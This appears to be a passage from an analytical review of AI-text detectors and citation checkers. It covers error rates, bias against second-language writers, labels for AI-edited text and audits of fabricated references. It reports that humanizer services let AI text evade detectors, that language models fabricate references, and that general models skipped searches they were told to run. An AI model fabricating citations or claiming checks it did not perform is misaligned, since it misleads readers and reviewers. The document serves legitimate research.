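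Some free detectors still do badly on this kind of writing. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 freely available detectors, none of them a leading commercial product, on 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers, each in two versions, before and after professional editing. Jeong works at Wordvice, which sells such editing. On the unedited documents from 2018 to 2022, the FPR was 0.0% for Binoculars, 25.2% for Fast-DetectGPT, 93.1% for a RoBERTa classifier and 100.0% for a simple measure of word rank. An FPR of 100% makes the default threshold useless for this material, whoever wrote it. The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so it can't show how much of the error is specific to second-language writing.

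The paired design keeps the author and content the same, so any change in whether a text is flagged comes from the wording. Editing lowered the false positive rate of the MAGE classifier from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%. A student who pays for proofreading or gets help from a university writing center can therefore become more or less likely to be flagged, depending on the software.

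Researchers have studied other groups much less. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing styles for AI. Research has established that some second-language writing is unusually predictable, but not that autistic writers' prose is. Still, the low average FPRs above don't rule out frequent false flags for a small group.

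### Other languages

The link between second-language writing and predictability does not hold in every language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) repeated the comparison in Czech, using a simple word-count model, a fine-tuned neural classifier and a commercial detector. Non-native speakers' essays were on average less predictable than native speakers', the reverse of the English result. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, summarizes the Czech study as finding no systematic bias. A finding about English essays in 2023 therefore may not hold for another language or another kind of detector.

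Ozaman tested five free, downloadable detectors on Kazakh text, though all five had been trained on English. He collected 3,811 passages that predated ChatGPT, from encyclopedia entries, news, websites and student work, and kept 1,530 of them for testing. A detector called TMR wrongly flagged 81.4% of those 1,530 passages, but flagged only about half of the AI text. Desklib flagged 59.3% of all human passages and 79.6% of the student essays and reports. Fakespot flagged 25.5% overall, and 87.6% of passages cut to their first 50 words. One detector flagged no human passages, but it also flagged no AI text.

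Changing the threshold did not help. When Ozaman set each detector to flag about 1% of human Kazakh text, none caught more than 1.3% of the AI text, close to the rate expected from random flagging. At the default settings, if AI wrote 5% of submissions, 93% of those flagged by Fakespot and 97% of those flagged by TMR would be human-written.

Ozaman, a native speaker, later checked a sample of 52 human passages from the benchmark and found only 33 fully sound. Many of the others were cut off or appeared to be translated. But TMR flagged 28 of the 33 sound passages, so poor data can't explain its failure. The Kazakh language can't explain it either, because a detector that Ozaman built for Kazakh flagged 0.9% of human passages and caught 85.2% of the text from familiar AI models. Those figures are somewhat optimistic, since he chose the detector's final design after seeing test results.

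The study did not test the leading commercial products. Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and Copyleaks do not list Kazakh as a supported language, and Turnitin returns no AI report outside its seven supported languages. The 81.4% describes what can happen when an institution downloads a free English detector and applies it to a language the detector was never trained on. It is not an error rate for the products that most universities buy. Ozaman also mentions a vendor with Kazakh university customers that advertises a 1% FPR for Kazakh, but he did not test its product.

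In languages they support, commercial detectors may miss AI text more often than they wrongly flag human text. Visokay and colleagues tested Pangram 4 on a benchmark in several languages other than English, with AI text from models of around 2023. It caught 70.8% of the AI text, while the open version caught 36.3%. A low flag rate in a language department is therefore weaker evidence that students are writing their own work than the same rate would be in an English department.

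### The thin evidence on Turnitin

Independent measurements of Turnitin's AI detector are scarce and old. Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested it in 2023 alongside 13 other tools. According to *writing under surveillance*, they concluded that the tools were "neither accurate nor reliable" and that their main tendency was to classify AI text as human. Because this conclusion covers the whole group and an early version of Turnitin's detector, instructors can't use it to determine the detector's error rate in 2026.

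The main evidence on whether Turnitin wrongly flags second-language writers more often comes from Turnitin itself, so it is not independent. After Liang and colleagues published their result, the company reported a significant gap in false positives between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, which are below its minimum length. This is plausible, since short texts are harder for every detector.

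Jabarian and Imas, Epoch AI, Isley and colleagues, and Visokay and colleagues all tested Pangram, and the first three also tested GPTZero. None tested Turnitin, probably in part because it is harder to access. On its benchmarking page, GPTZero praises Originality.ai and Pangram for letting outsiders run their detectors automatically on large sets of text, and contrasts Turnitin with them. GPTZero competes with Turnitin, so it has an incentive to point this out. Still, without such access, a researcher can't easily score thousands of old essays, and the low FPRs measured for Pangram and GPTZero don't show how often Turnitin flags an honest student.

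## Judging text that a person and an AI wrote together

The error rates so far describe texts written entirely by a person or entirely by an AI, but much is now written by both. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of writing requests asked the chatbot to change text the user had supplied. When a person drafts a text and an AI then rewords, corrects or translates it, the text is AI-assisted. Whether a detector is wrong to flag it depends on the institution's rules.

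### Deciding what the offence is

An institution should decide what AI use it forbids before it buys a detector. It could forbid any AI wording, in which case a student who has a chatbot smooth three sentences has broken the rule. It could forbid only undisclosed AI use, in which case the same student needs to add a note disclosing the help. Or it could require the thinking to be the student's own and allow any help with polishing the prose.

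The admissions program that Isley and colleagues studied had the strictest kind of rule. Applicants signed a statement that they had received no prohibited help with writing or translation, and from 2023 the statement also ruled out generative AI. The program did not run detectors on the essays, but if it had, a flag on an AI-polished essay would have been correct. GPTZero's "AI" label suits such a rule because it covers human writing that an AI has rewritten. At a university that lets students improve their style with a chatbot, the same flag could lead to a false accusation.

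Detectors only measure traces of AI in the wording, so they can't show whether a student thought of the argument, read the sources or told the instructor about using a chatbot. Pangram (2025) acknowledges in its announcement of version 3.0 that it cannot infer where an idea came from. A student who gets an argument from ChatGPT and writes it up in her own words leaves no trace, while one who has ChatGPT translate her own essay may leave traces in every sentence.

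Thai and colleagues distinguish two forms of joint writing. In the first, a person writes one paragraph and an AI writes the next, so each sentence has one author and software can try to find the boundary. In the second, an AI rewrites what a person wrote. The ideas are then the person's and much of the wording is the AI's, so it makes no sense to label any one sentence "human" or "AI". Highlighting suspicious sentences doesn't help much here, because GPTZero says AI editing usually changes most sentences in a document.

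### Rewriting 642 abstracts

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested how detectors treat abstracts rewritten by an AI. They collected 642 English abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–2015 and 336 from 2023–2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote three new versions of each. It refined the abstract alone, refined it with the full article available, and wrote a new one from the article without seeing the original. The team scored every version with Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero and counted a score of 0.5 or more as a flag.

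| Share flagged (Pangram / GPTZero) | 2013–2015 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% / 0% | 14.9% / 8.9% |
| Refined from the abstract alone | 64.4% / 37.6% | 80.1% / 48.5% |
| Refined with the article to hand | 80.1% / 45.4% | 82.1% / 51.2% |
| Newly written from the article | 97.4% / 84.3% | 97.3% / 85.1% |

Neither product flagged any of the 306 older originals, which supports a false positive rate below about 1% for each. Both products also distinguished the originals from the refined versions well. In the older group, a randomly chosen refined abstract scored higher than a randomly chosen original 98% of the time on Pangram and 92% on GPTZero.

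The detectors were much worse at showing how much the AI had done. Among the older papers, Pangram was only about 1.5 times as likely to flag an abstract that Gemini had written from scratch as one that it had refined, and GPTZero was about 2.2 times as likely. A flag from either product is therefore strong evidence that an AI worked on the text, but weak evidence about whether the author had written a draft first.

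Moving the threshold barely changed the results because few texts scored in the middle of the range. When Karr and colleagues raised it from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of refined recent abstracts that Pangram flagged fell from 85.1% to 79.8%, and the share that GPTZero flagged fell from 49.4% to 48.2%.

The detectors' flag rates on recent original abstracts varied greatly by field. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of the theology abstracts, while GPTZero flagged 1.1% and 15.2%. In an appendix, the paper calls the overall rates inconsistent with the vendors' advertised false positive rates of under 1%. The data don't establish this, because some authors may have used AI, and the paper says elsewhere that these are flag rates and not confirmed false positives.

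The older abstracts suggest that most of the flags were right. The detectors flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–2015, though they should have flagged some if they mistook theological prose for AI output. Pangram flagged 14.9% of recent originals and has a false positive rate below 1%, so at most about 7% of those flags are wrong, unless unaided abstract writing has changed since 2015. The gap between fields probably reflects how often authors in each field let an AI reword their abstracts.

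### Is honest editing riskier than evasion?

Karr and colleagues then ran every version through a humanizer, a commercial service that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. After this, each detector passed at least about 96% of the AI rewrites. The researchers conclude that writers who use AI editing honestly now run a higher risk of punishment than those who evade detectors.

The main weakness of this argument is the editing prompt, an instruction to Gemini to rewrite the abstract so that it would "sound better and more human-like" and to make at least some changes. A student who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar is asking for much less. The paper's summary presents the refined abstracts as a proxy for editing that complies with guidelines, but an appendix states that the prompt is closer to light generative rewriting. The figures of 64% to 80% therefore don't measure the risk to someone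 who only had an AI correct the punctuation.

A vendor can also fairly reply that flagging these abstracts is correct detection, because Gemini rewrote the prose and institutions buy the software to find AI prose. Karr and colleagues count the same flags as successes when they calculate how much AI text the detectors miss, and as a danger to honest writers when they discuss policy. They explain this openly and warn against treating the two rates as entries in one table of errors. The claim that honest editing is riskier therefore applies only where the rules permit this much rewriting.

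The comparison also changes two things at once, since the dishonest writer has AI write the whole abstract and also uses a humanizer, while the honest writer only has AI refine the text. Without a humanizer, abstracts written entirely by Gemini had the highest flag rate, about 97% on Pangram. When the refined abstracts were humanized, they also mostly went undetected, with each detector flagging under 4% of them. The humanizer therefore lowers the risk of being flagged for both writers.

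The team did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their meaning. An abstract that misstates the paper's findings could pass Pangram and still be rejected by any supervisor who reads it. The study also tested published abstracts rather than student essays, used only one rewriting model and one humanizer, and measured whether text was flagged, not whether anyone was punished. Pangram has since replaced the version tested. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the company's description of the new model, reports better detection of humanized text but gives no figure for it.

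Even allowing for these objections, an institution that acts on scores alone will mostly catch people who didn't try to hide their AI use, including some who saw no reason to. People can sometimes hide it without a humanizer. In Epoch AI's test, about a tenth of the AI passages written in imitation of a particular author got past Pangram and GPTZero.

### What "mixed" and "AI-assisted" labels mean

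Vendors have responded by adding categories between "human" and "AI". Since December 2025, Pangram has offered "lightly AI-assisted" for surface changes such as grammar fixes, new phrasing and translation, and "moderately AI-assisted" for restructuring, changes of tone or added detail. GPTZero's *What do AI subclass categories mean?* divides the "mixed" label into documents that combine human and AI passages, and "AI Polished" text, which a person wrote and an AI tool edited.

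GPTZero tells teachers that its "AI polished" label means the core ideas and structure are the student's own work. The essay's wording can't establish that, because a student might have ChatGPT plan the essay, write it up by hand and then have the chatbot polish it. Pangram is more careful, and describes the line between its categories as "more of an art than a science".

GPTZero's percentages are also easy to misread. GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results* gives the example of a human article polished by ChatGPT, which the software scored as 4% AI, 57% mixed and 39% human. These are the probabilities of three verdicts on the whole document, so the 4% does not mean that AI wrote 4% of it. A tester who looks only at the "AI" probability would count this article as unflagged, even though the software gave a 61% probability that AI was involved.

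A "mixed" result from one product isn't equivalent to a "mixed" result from another. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that, of the same 105 news articles, Pangram labeled 17 "mixed" and GPTZero labeled five. They needed a yes-or-no answer, so they added each article's "mixed" score to its "AI" score and compared the total with its "human" score. This reclassified 14 of Pangram's 17 mixed articles, and all five of GPTZero's, as AI. An instructor who treats "mixed" as a kind of "AI" makes the same conversion, usually without noticing.

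The same product can label a text differently depending on the customer's account. When Pangram introduced the new categories, it switched them off by default for free users. With the categories off, it labelled lightly assisted text "human" and moderately assisted text "AI-generated". A student with a free account and an instructor with a subscription could therefore get different labels for the same essay.

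### Scoring the amount of editing

Pangram's labels come from a method that Thai and colleagues, most of whom work at the company, published under the name EditLens. They started with human texts from before 2022 and had AI models edit them, using 303 different instructions. Because they had both versions, they could measure how far each edit had moved the text:

amount of editing = 1 − similarity(original, edited version)

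The similarity comes from a language model that represents each text as a list of numbers. The team then trained a detector to predict the amount of editing from the edited version alone, because instructors usually don't have an earlier draft. To check the measure, they asked three people with long experience of AI text which of two edited versions an AI had changed more. The measure matched their choices reasonably well, though far from perfectly.

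Without the original draft, a detector's best possible prediction is an average over all the drafts that could have led to the submitted text. Two students who hand in the same words therefore get the same score, even if one began with a complete draft and the other with a one-line prompt. More training can improve the average but can't show which draft a particular student began with.

A single score also hides how the AI's changes were distributed. *MixDetect* (2026) defines the overall amount of editing as the share of the text the AI changed (scope) multiplied by how heavily it changed that share (intensity). An essay scores 0.2 if the AI lightly changes 80% of it (an intensity of 0.25) or completely rewrites 20% of it (an intensity of 1). An instructor might well permit the first and object to the second, especially if the rewritten part contains the argument.

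Pangram has published an example of how it labels human writing edited by AI. It had ChatGPT edit a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro in three ways. When ChatGPT was asked to clean the paragraph up for a literary journal, the result scored 0.52, which Pangram labeled lightly edited. When it was asked for more vibrant language, the result scored 0.79 and was labeled moderately edited. When it was asked to rewrite the paragraph in Ishiguro's style, the result scored 0.89 and was labeled fully AI-generated, so text with that label can start as a human draft.

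Those scores were correct for version 3.0. In May 2026, Pangram changed the scale so that scores between 0.5 and 0.75 mean "moderately AI-assisted". A score of 0.52, which it had earlier called light, now falls in that range. Anyone writing a rule that includes a score should also include the version.

### How well the labels work

In Thai and colleagues' own test, EditLens recognized AI-edited text much better than GPTZero, with an F1 score of 86.8 compared with 50.9. The F1 score combines precision and detection rate into one number with a maximum of 100. The test favored EditLens because most of the test texts came from the same sources and AI models as its training data. When the team tried an AI model that was absent from the training data, EditLens's average F1 score over the three categories fell from 90.4 to 85.0.

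False alarms may be more common than Pangram's figures suggest. The company reported that version 3.0 gave 0.16% of human-written essays one of its three AI labels. In the admissions data, version 3.1 labeled 1.4% to 2.8% of genuine essays "AI" or "mixed". That is roughly 9 to 18 times the share Pangram reported, though the essays and versions differ.

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, ran the largest outside test. Three AI models edited 980 human texts from Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit and research abstracts, producing 273,420 versions, and an open version of EditLens sorted them:

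| Type of edit | Labeled human | Labeled edited | Labeled AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 41.7% | 57.3% | 1.1% |
| Paraphrasing | 4.7% | 75.2% | 20.1% |
| Tone | 4.4% | 67.2% | 28.4% |
| Clarity | 2.9% | 59.6% | 37.5% |
| All edits | 5.2% | 67.8% | 27.0% |

The grammar row is reassuring, and it shows that Karr and colleagues' results may depend heavily on their prompt. The next result is more worrying. EditLens labeled more than a third of the texts edited for clarity AI-generated, even though writers who use English as a second language have good reason to ask for such edits and many instructors would consider them harmless.

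The overall rate of 27% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the models had changed more than 60% of the wording in over half of the versions. Where they had changed at most 20%, EditLens labeled only 0.1% of versions as AI-generated. But Shan and colleagues chose the cutoffs between labels to give the best results on their test data, and took their editing instructions from the EditLens project, so EditLens may do worse in practice. The open version may also perform differently from the commercial product.

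A simple classifier using 14 measurements, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary, was better than EditLens at telling edited text from generated text, but worse at telling edited text from human text. Averaging their scores separated edited from generated text more accurately than EditLens alone, but separated edited from human text somewhat less accurately.

The type of edit also matters more than which tool made it. Thai and colleagues applied nine of Grammarly's standard edits to 197 human texts. EditLens scores were lowest for "Fix any mistakes" and much higher for summaries and added detail. We can therefore conclude little from a student's use of Grammarly, as in the Adelphi University case, without knowing which edits the student accepted. If GPTZero's planned sale to Grammarly's owner goes through, the same company will sell both the editing tool and a detector.

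Labels for translated text are just as uncertain. After Pangram scored the peer reviews for a large AI conference in 2025, one reviewer reported that it had labeled all of her reviews fully human, though an AI had smoothed the English. Another said he had written his reviews in Chinese and used GPT to translate them. Pangram's definition counts translation as light assistance, but it labeled one of his reviews lightly edited, two moderately edited and two heavily edited. These are only two people's reports, but they show how far a label can depart from the vendor's definition.

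### Lightly polished Arabic articles

The choice of chatbot can affect a detector's verdict as much as the amount of editing does. In an early sign of this, *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) found that the detectors it tested classified an average of 46% of English texts polished by Llama 2 as AI-generated, but only 23% of those polished by DeepSeek-V3.

*AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 400 Arabic news and blog articles from 2020 or earlier. Ten AI models polished each article at four levels, from 10% to 75%. The team had no automated access to the commercial detectors, so they pasted in texts by hand and used only 100 of the articles. Originality.ai classified 92% of the 100 originals as human. That fell to 12% when Mistral or Gemma 3 was asked for a 10% polish, but only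 to 90% when Claude Sonnet 4 was given the same request.

The "10%" refers to the amount of editing requested, and the actual amount varied by model. The study measured overlap by dividing the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If an editor replaces one word in ten, the overlap is 9/11, or 82%. Claude's versions averaged 89%, equivalent to replacing about 6% of the words. Mistral's averaged 65%, or about 21% of the words, and Gemma's 45%, or about 38%. Some of the "slightly polished" articles were therefore heavily rewritten, and flagging them is easier to defend than the paper's title suggests.

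Results also varied with the model that did the rewriting. Llama 4 and Mistral changed the articles by about the same amount, with an average overlap of 65% for both, yet Originality.ai classified 71% of Llama's versions as human and only 12% of Mistral's. When Claude was asked for a 75% polish, it replaced nearly half the words, and 71% of its versions still passed as human. A student could therefore be flagged for a modest edit while a classmate who made far larger changes with a different chatbot was not.

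The study is good evidence that light polishing can change a detector's verdict, but not a reliable estimate of how often it does. For all ten models, Originality.ai's result was identical at the 10% and 25% levels, which is hard to explain if the team tested separately edited texts. The detector also wrongly flagged 8% of the untouched Arabic articles, far more than the leading products flag in English.

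### Three students under three rules

Suppose Amina writes her essay without AI. Ben writes a full draft and has a chatbot rewrite it for style. Carl pastes the question into a chatbot and hands in the answer. If the rule forbids any AI wording, Ben and Carl have both broken it. If it requires disclosure, each has broken it only if he did not disclose using AI. If it requires the student's own thinking, only Carl has broken it.

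Suppose there are 100 students of each kind, and Pangram flags them at the rates Karr and colleagues found for the 2013–2015 abstracts: none of the Aminas, 64 of the Bens and 97 of the Carls. For the disclosure rule, suppose also that half of the Bens declare their AI use and none of the Carls do.

| Rule | Students who broke it | Right flags | Wrong flags | Rule-breakers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
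| No AI wording | 200 | 161 | 0 | 39 |
| No undisclosed AI use | 150 | 129 | 32 | 21 |
| The thinking must be the student's own | 100 | 97 | 64 | 3 |

All 161 flags are correct under the first rule, but 20% are wrong under the second and 40% under the third. Switching to GPTZero wouldn't solve the problem, because at its error rates 31% of flags would still be wrong under the third rule, and it would miss 16 of the Carls.

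Under the disclosure rule, the institution can clear the 32 wrongly flagged people like Ben by reading their declarations, but it can't use the flag to check whether a declaration is complete. For example, if Carl had no draft but declares that he used AI "to improve the wording", his score won't show that the declaration is misleading.

Under the third rule, the share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how many students are like Ben. If there are two Bens for every Carl, 57% of flags are wrong. If there are 100 of each, but every Carl uses a humanizer that works as well as the one in the study, Pangram flags 64 Bens and at most four Carls, so at least 94% of its flags are wrong. Under a ban on all AI wording, all 200 students would have broken the rule, so those same flags would be correct, but Pangram would miss at least 132 of the students.

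## Checking reference lists for works that do not exist

It is easier to check whether a cited work exists than how much of a paragraph an AI wrote, because a person can look the work up. When a reference checker finds no match, the reference may be fabricated, or the software may have misread the entry or searched databases that don't list the work.

Language models fabricate references because they assemble them from likely pieces, as they do sentences. A fabricated reference often combines real authors and a real journal with a plausible title. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, nearly all from 2025, by asking them to list papers in 40 areas of computer science. Between 14% and 95% of the references were invalid, depending on the model, and access to online search did not consistently help.

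### Missing works, careless citations and unsupported claims

A reference can fail because the work doesn't exist, the title, year or authors are wrong, or the work doesn't support the claim. Checkers mainly look for works that don't exist, and many also report wrong details. Checking whether a work supports the claim it is cited for is much harder. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes unsupported claims as the more common problem, and reliable ways to detect them are still in development. A clean report from a checker is therefore not evidence that the author read any of the works listed.

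A careless citation can easily make a real work look nonexistent. Xu and colleagues found a 2021 conference paper that cited "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". Neither Google Scholar nor the computer science database DBLP listed that title. After a long search, the team found a paper by the same two authors at the same conference, with a much longer title that spelled out the abbreviations. Human authors also copy each other's mistakes. A wrong title for AugMix, a well-known machine learning paper, appeared in 16 of the papers the team studied.

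Counts of fabricated references depend on where the line is drawn between carelessness and fabrication. GPTZero calls a reference hallucinated if it has errors typical of language models, such as a paraphrased title or invented coauthors, and excludes misspellings and dead links. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) labels a reference fake if any essential detail is wrong, so a real paper assigned to the wrong journal counts as fake. *GhostCite* reports untraceable references, which made up 603 of its 739 invalid references, separately from the 136 that were real works with badly wrong details.

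### From a PDF to a flag

A checker must first find the reference list in a PDF and split it into entries. Columns, page breaks and unusual citation styles cause mistakes. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) tested an open-source checker, Hallucinator, on largely the same references in two forms. It wrongly flagged 3% of the real references when given clean bibliography files. When given PDFs, it returned results for only 579 of 1,015 real references and wrongly flagged 17% of those. An editor who can get the author's bibliography file should check that instead of the PDF.

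The software then splits each entry into authors, title, year, journal, and identifiers such as the DOI, a permanent code for a publication. In Li and colleagues' test, a parser with fixed rules extracted the authors correctly 85.6% of the time, and adding a language model raised this to 98.2%. But a language model may split the same entry differently on each run, as *Hallucination Detector* (2026) notes about the AtomGPT reference checker, so the same reference could pass one check and fail another.

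The checker then searches for each work, usually in databases such as Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and sometimes on the open web. No database is complete, and books, older works, archival documents and articles in regional journals are often missing, especially if they aren't in English. HalluCiteChecker searches only DBLP, the preprint server arXiv and an archive of computational linguistics papers, so it is likely to miss most works of history or medicine.

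Zhao and colleagues measured how much these early steps matter by searching two large databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. At first, 4.9% had no match. That fell to 2.33% when they removed websites and other non-academic sources, and to 1.54% when they extracted the remaining titles more carefully. They then looked up the rest in Google Scholar. If a checker had stopped after the first search, most of its flags would have been due to its own limitations.

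If the search returns candidates, the software must check whether any of them is the cited work. Xu and colleagues compare only titles, using Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other. They require a similarity of at least 0.9, so a title of 100 characters may differ by about ten characters, or a word or two. This test can reject a real paper that was retitled between preprint and publication, and it can accept a fabricated title that differs from a real one by one short word.

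Checkers that compare more fields catch more fabricated references, but they also wrongly flag more real ones over small details. For example, a 2022 preprint may come out in a journal in 2024, and both years are correct, so Shi and colleagues' checker accepts differences of up to two years between a preprint and the published version. AtomGPT's checker combines the similarity of title, authors and journal into one score and labels a reference verified at 80 or above, partial from 60 to 79, and likely hallucinated below 60. An intermediate label is useful because many flags only mean that the evidence is incomplete.

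Xu and colleagues also show what even a careful checker produces. They ran theirs on about 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at AI and computer security conferences. After they filtered out extraction errors, 2,530 references remained flagged. People then checked every one by hand:

| Result of the manual check | References | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine academic work | 1,301 | 51.4% |
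| Website, blog or other non-academic source | 490 | 19.4% |
| Real work with badly wrong details | 136 | 5.4% |
| Untraceable work | 603 | 23.8% |

The checker wrongly flagged 1,791 of about 2.2 million acceptable references, a false positive rate of 0.08%. But 71% of its flags were wrong, because invalid references were even rarer. To estimate how many it missed, the team examined 400 references that had passed and found no invalid ones. By the rule of three, that supports a rate below 0.75%, which would still allow up to about 16,000 invalid references among those that passed. The sample is therefore too small to show that the checker caught most of the invalid references.

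### How many papers are affected

Maxim Topaz and colleagues published the best-known audit of fabricated references as a letter in The Lancet. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, they checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found more than 4,000 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

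One in 277 is probably too low. The audit covered only references with a DOI or PubMed number, about three-quarters of the total, and many invented references lack a working identifier. Zhao and colleagues estimated that PubMed Central, the archive that the Lancet team used, had about 8,140 hallucinated references for August 2025 alone. That is roughly twice what the audit found in just over three years. They measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before ChatGPT rather than classifying individual references, so their estimate would also count references that have become harder to match for other reasons. The true rate may be well above the audit's and well below theirs.

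The Lancet team used AI to separate fabrications from formatting problems and validated this step on 500 records. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacks considerable detail about its methods. The rise in fabricated references is more certain than their exact level, because Zhao and colleagues used a quite different method and also found a sharp rise from mid-2024.

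*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes a broader sample that Nature's news team examined with the vendor Grounded AI. Grounded AI's tool, Veracity, checked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers and ranked them by risk. The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist, 22 had suspicious references that were genuine, and 13 remained unclear. If 65 in 4,000 is typical, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million publications from 2025 contain an invalid reference.

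This estimate may also be low, because Veracity found some risk in a few hundred more publications that nobody checked. The 65 confirmed cases are a poor guide to Veracity's precision in normal use, since they come from the top of a ranked list, where a tool should be right most often.

GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The company's report, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, has a table of 100 references flagged as hallucinated. They come from 51 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned, and 13 of them come from a single paper. The report's text also gives the number of affected papers as 51, but the table's heading gives it as 53.

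According to GPTZero, a human expert checked each of the 100 references. Most seem to be wholly invented, but some are corrupted versions of real ones. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a manual classification that put 66% in the first group and 27% in the second. One team told GPTZero that a reference in its listed paper had gone wrong when it was generated, and supplied the real work it had meant to cite.

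These counts put the share of affected papers at about 0.2% to 2% for 2025. The rate among submissions can be far higher. Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Nature she had rejected 25% of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references. Grounded AI's chief executive says Veracity finds about ten times as many potentially problematic references in submissions as in published work.

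### What GPTZero claims and what others measured

GPTZero says its checker catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations. The company concedes that the false-positive rate is "higher" because the tool flags anything it can't verify online, but it gives no number. Readers can't calculate the rate from the NeurIPS scan either, because GPTZero published neither the total number of flags nor a check of the references that passed. The scan's 100 confirmed cases show that the tool can find fabrications, so the page reporting them also works as an advertisement.

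GPTZero did much worse in two outside tests. In *CiteAudit*'s test on references from real manuscripts, it caught 72% of the fake ones and wrongly flagged 47% of the real ones. In Li and colleagues' test, it caught 67% of deliberately altered references and wrongly flagged 37% of the real ones. Each team was presenting its own checker, which came out best in its test. Some of GPTZero's misses are also debatable, because about a sixth of Li and colleagues' altered references had only a wrong conference or journal, which, by that team's own description, GPTZero does not check.

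The false-positive rates are harder to excuse, but they don't match the tool's results on a larger scale. GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to another AI conference, ICLR 2026, and flagged 9,000 for manual checking. Even if every flag had been wrong, the false-positive rate would have been about 1.3%. GPTZero may have filtered its flags before passing them on, or the test references may have been unusually hard to match. Either way, a buyer can't rely on the 37% and 47% or on the claimed 99%.

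The conference's decisions give a rough estimate of precision. About 1,000 manuscripts had flagged references, and Li and colleagues collected 647 submissions that the chairs rejected for fabricated references. If all 647 came from the flagged group, nearly two-thirds of the flagged manuscripts had a fabricated reference. The chairs named only 807 references in these rejections, or about 9% of the 9,000 flags, but they had little reason to keep checking a paper after finding one fabrication.

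*CiteAudit* contains 6,475 real and 2,967 fake references in two parts. For one part, the team took verified bibliographic records and altered some of them. For the other, it collected references from real papers and manuscripts and checked them by hand. The share of real references that each system wrongly flagged varied enormously:

| System | Verified records (3,586 real) | Real manuscripts (2,889 real) |
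|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 17% | 47% |
| *CiteAudit*'s own checker | 4% | 5% |

Gemini and Shi and colleagues' own checker had consistent results on the two parts, but GPT-5.2 went from no false flags to flagging nearly half of the real references, and Claude improved by 68 percentage points. The team nevertheless describes the results as consistent. Messier references could explain why GPT-5.2 and GPTZero did worse on real manuscripts, but not why Claude did better. The team also found that general-purpose models did not reliably search even when told to, so some of these verdicts may have been guesses.

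Newer models did much better in Li and colleagues' test. Working from PDFs, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 5% of the real references as hallucinated and caught 90% of the altered ones, while Claude 4.7 Opus wrongly flagged 2% and caught 80%. The two tests used different references and instructions, which may explain part of the gap. A 5% false-positive rate is still far too high for routine screening, as the arithmetic below shows.

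Free checkers are no safer. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five of them on 104 references that they had verified by hand. Of these, 71 were real and 33 had some problem, from a wrong DOI to a work that could not be found:

| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
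| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

HalRef flagged real references about as often as problematic ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart in this test. The test may understate the tool's accuracy, because HalRef is designed for PDFs in the format of one group of conferences. All 104 references came from three documents, and a single layout problem can cause errors in dozens of entries, so adding a fourth document could change the percentages a lot. However, the testers have no product to sell, and all five tools wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the real references.

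Several commercial reference checkers seem not to have been independently tested. Shi et al. and Li et al. both name Citely, SwanRef and CiteCheck as existing products, but tested none of them. Nature's journalists checked some of Veracity's output, but their checks don't give a false positive rate or a detection rate. IOP Publishing already uses Veracity to screen submissions to all its own journals. Detectors of AI-written text, such as Pangram, can't replace reference checkers because they don't look up references.

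### Fifty references in every paper

The chance of a false flag grows with the number of references checked, as it does with the number of essays a student submits. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of genuine references and its errors are independent, a paper with 50 genuine references has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. If the checker wrongly flags 0.01%, the chance is 0.5%.

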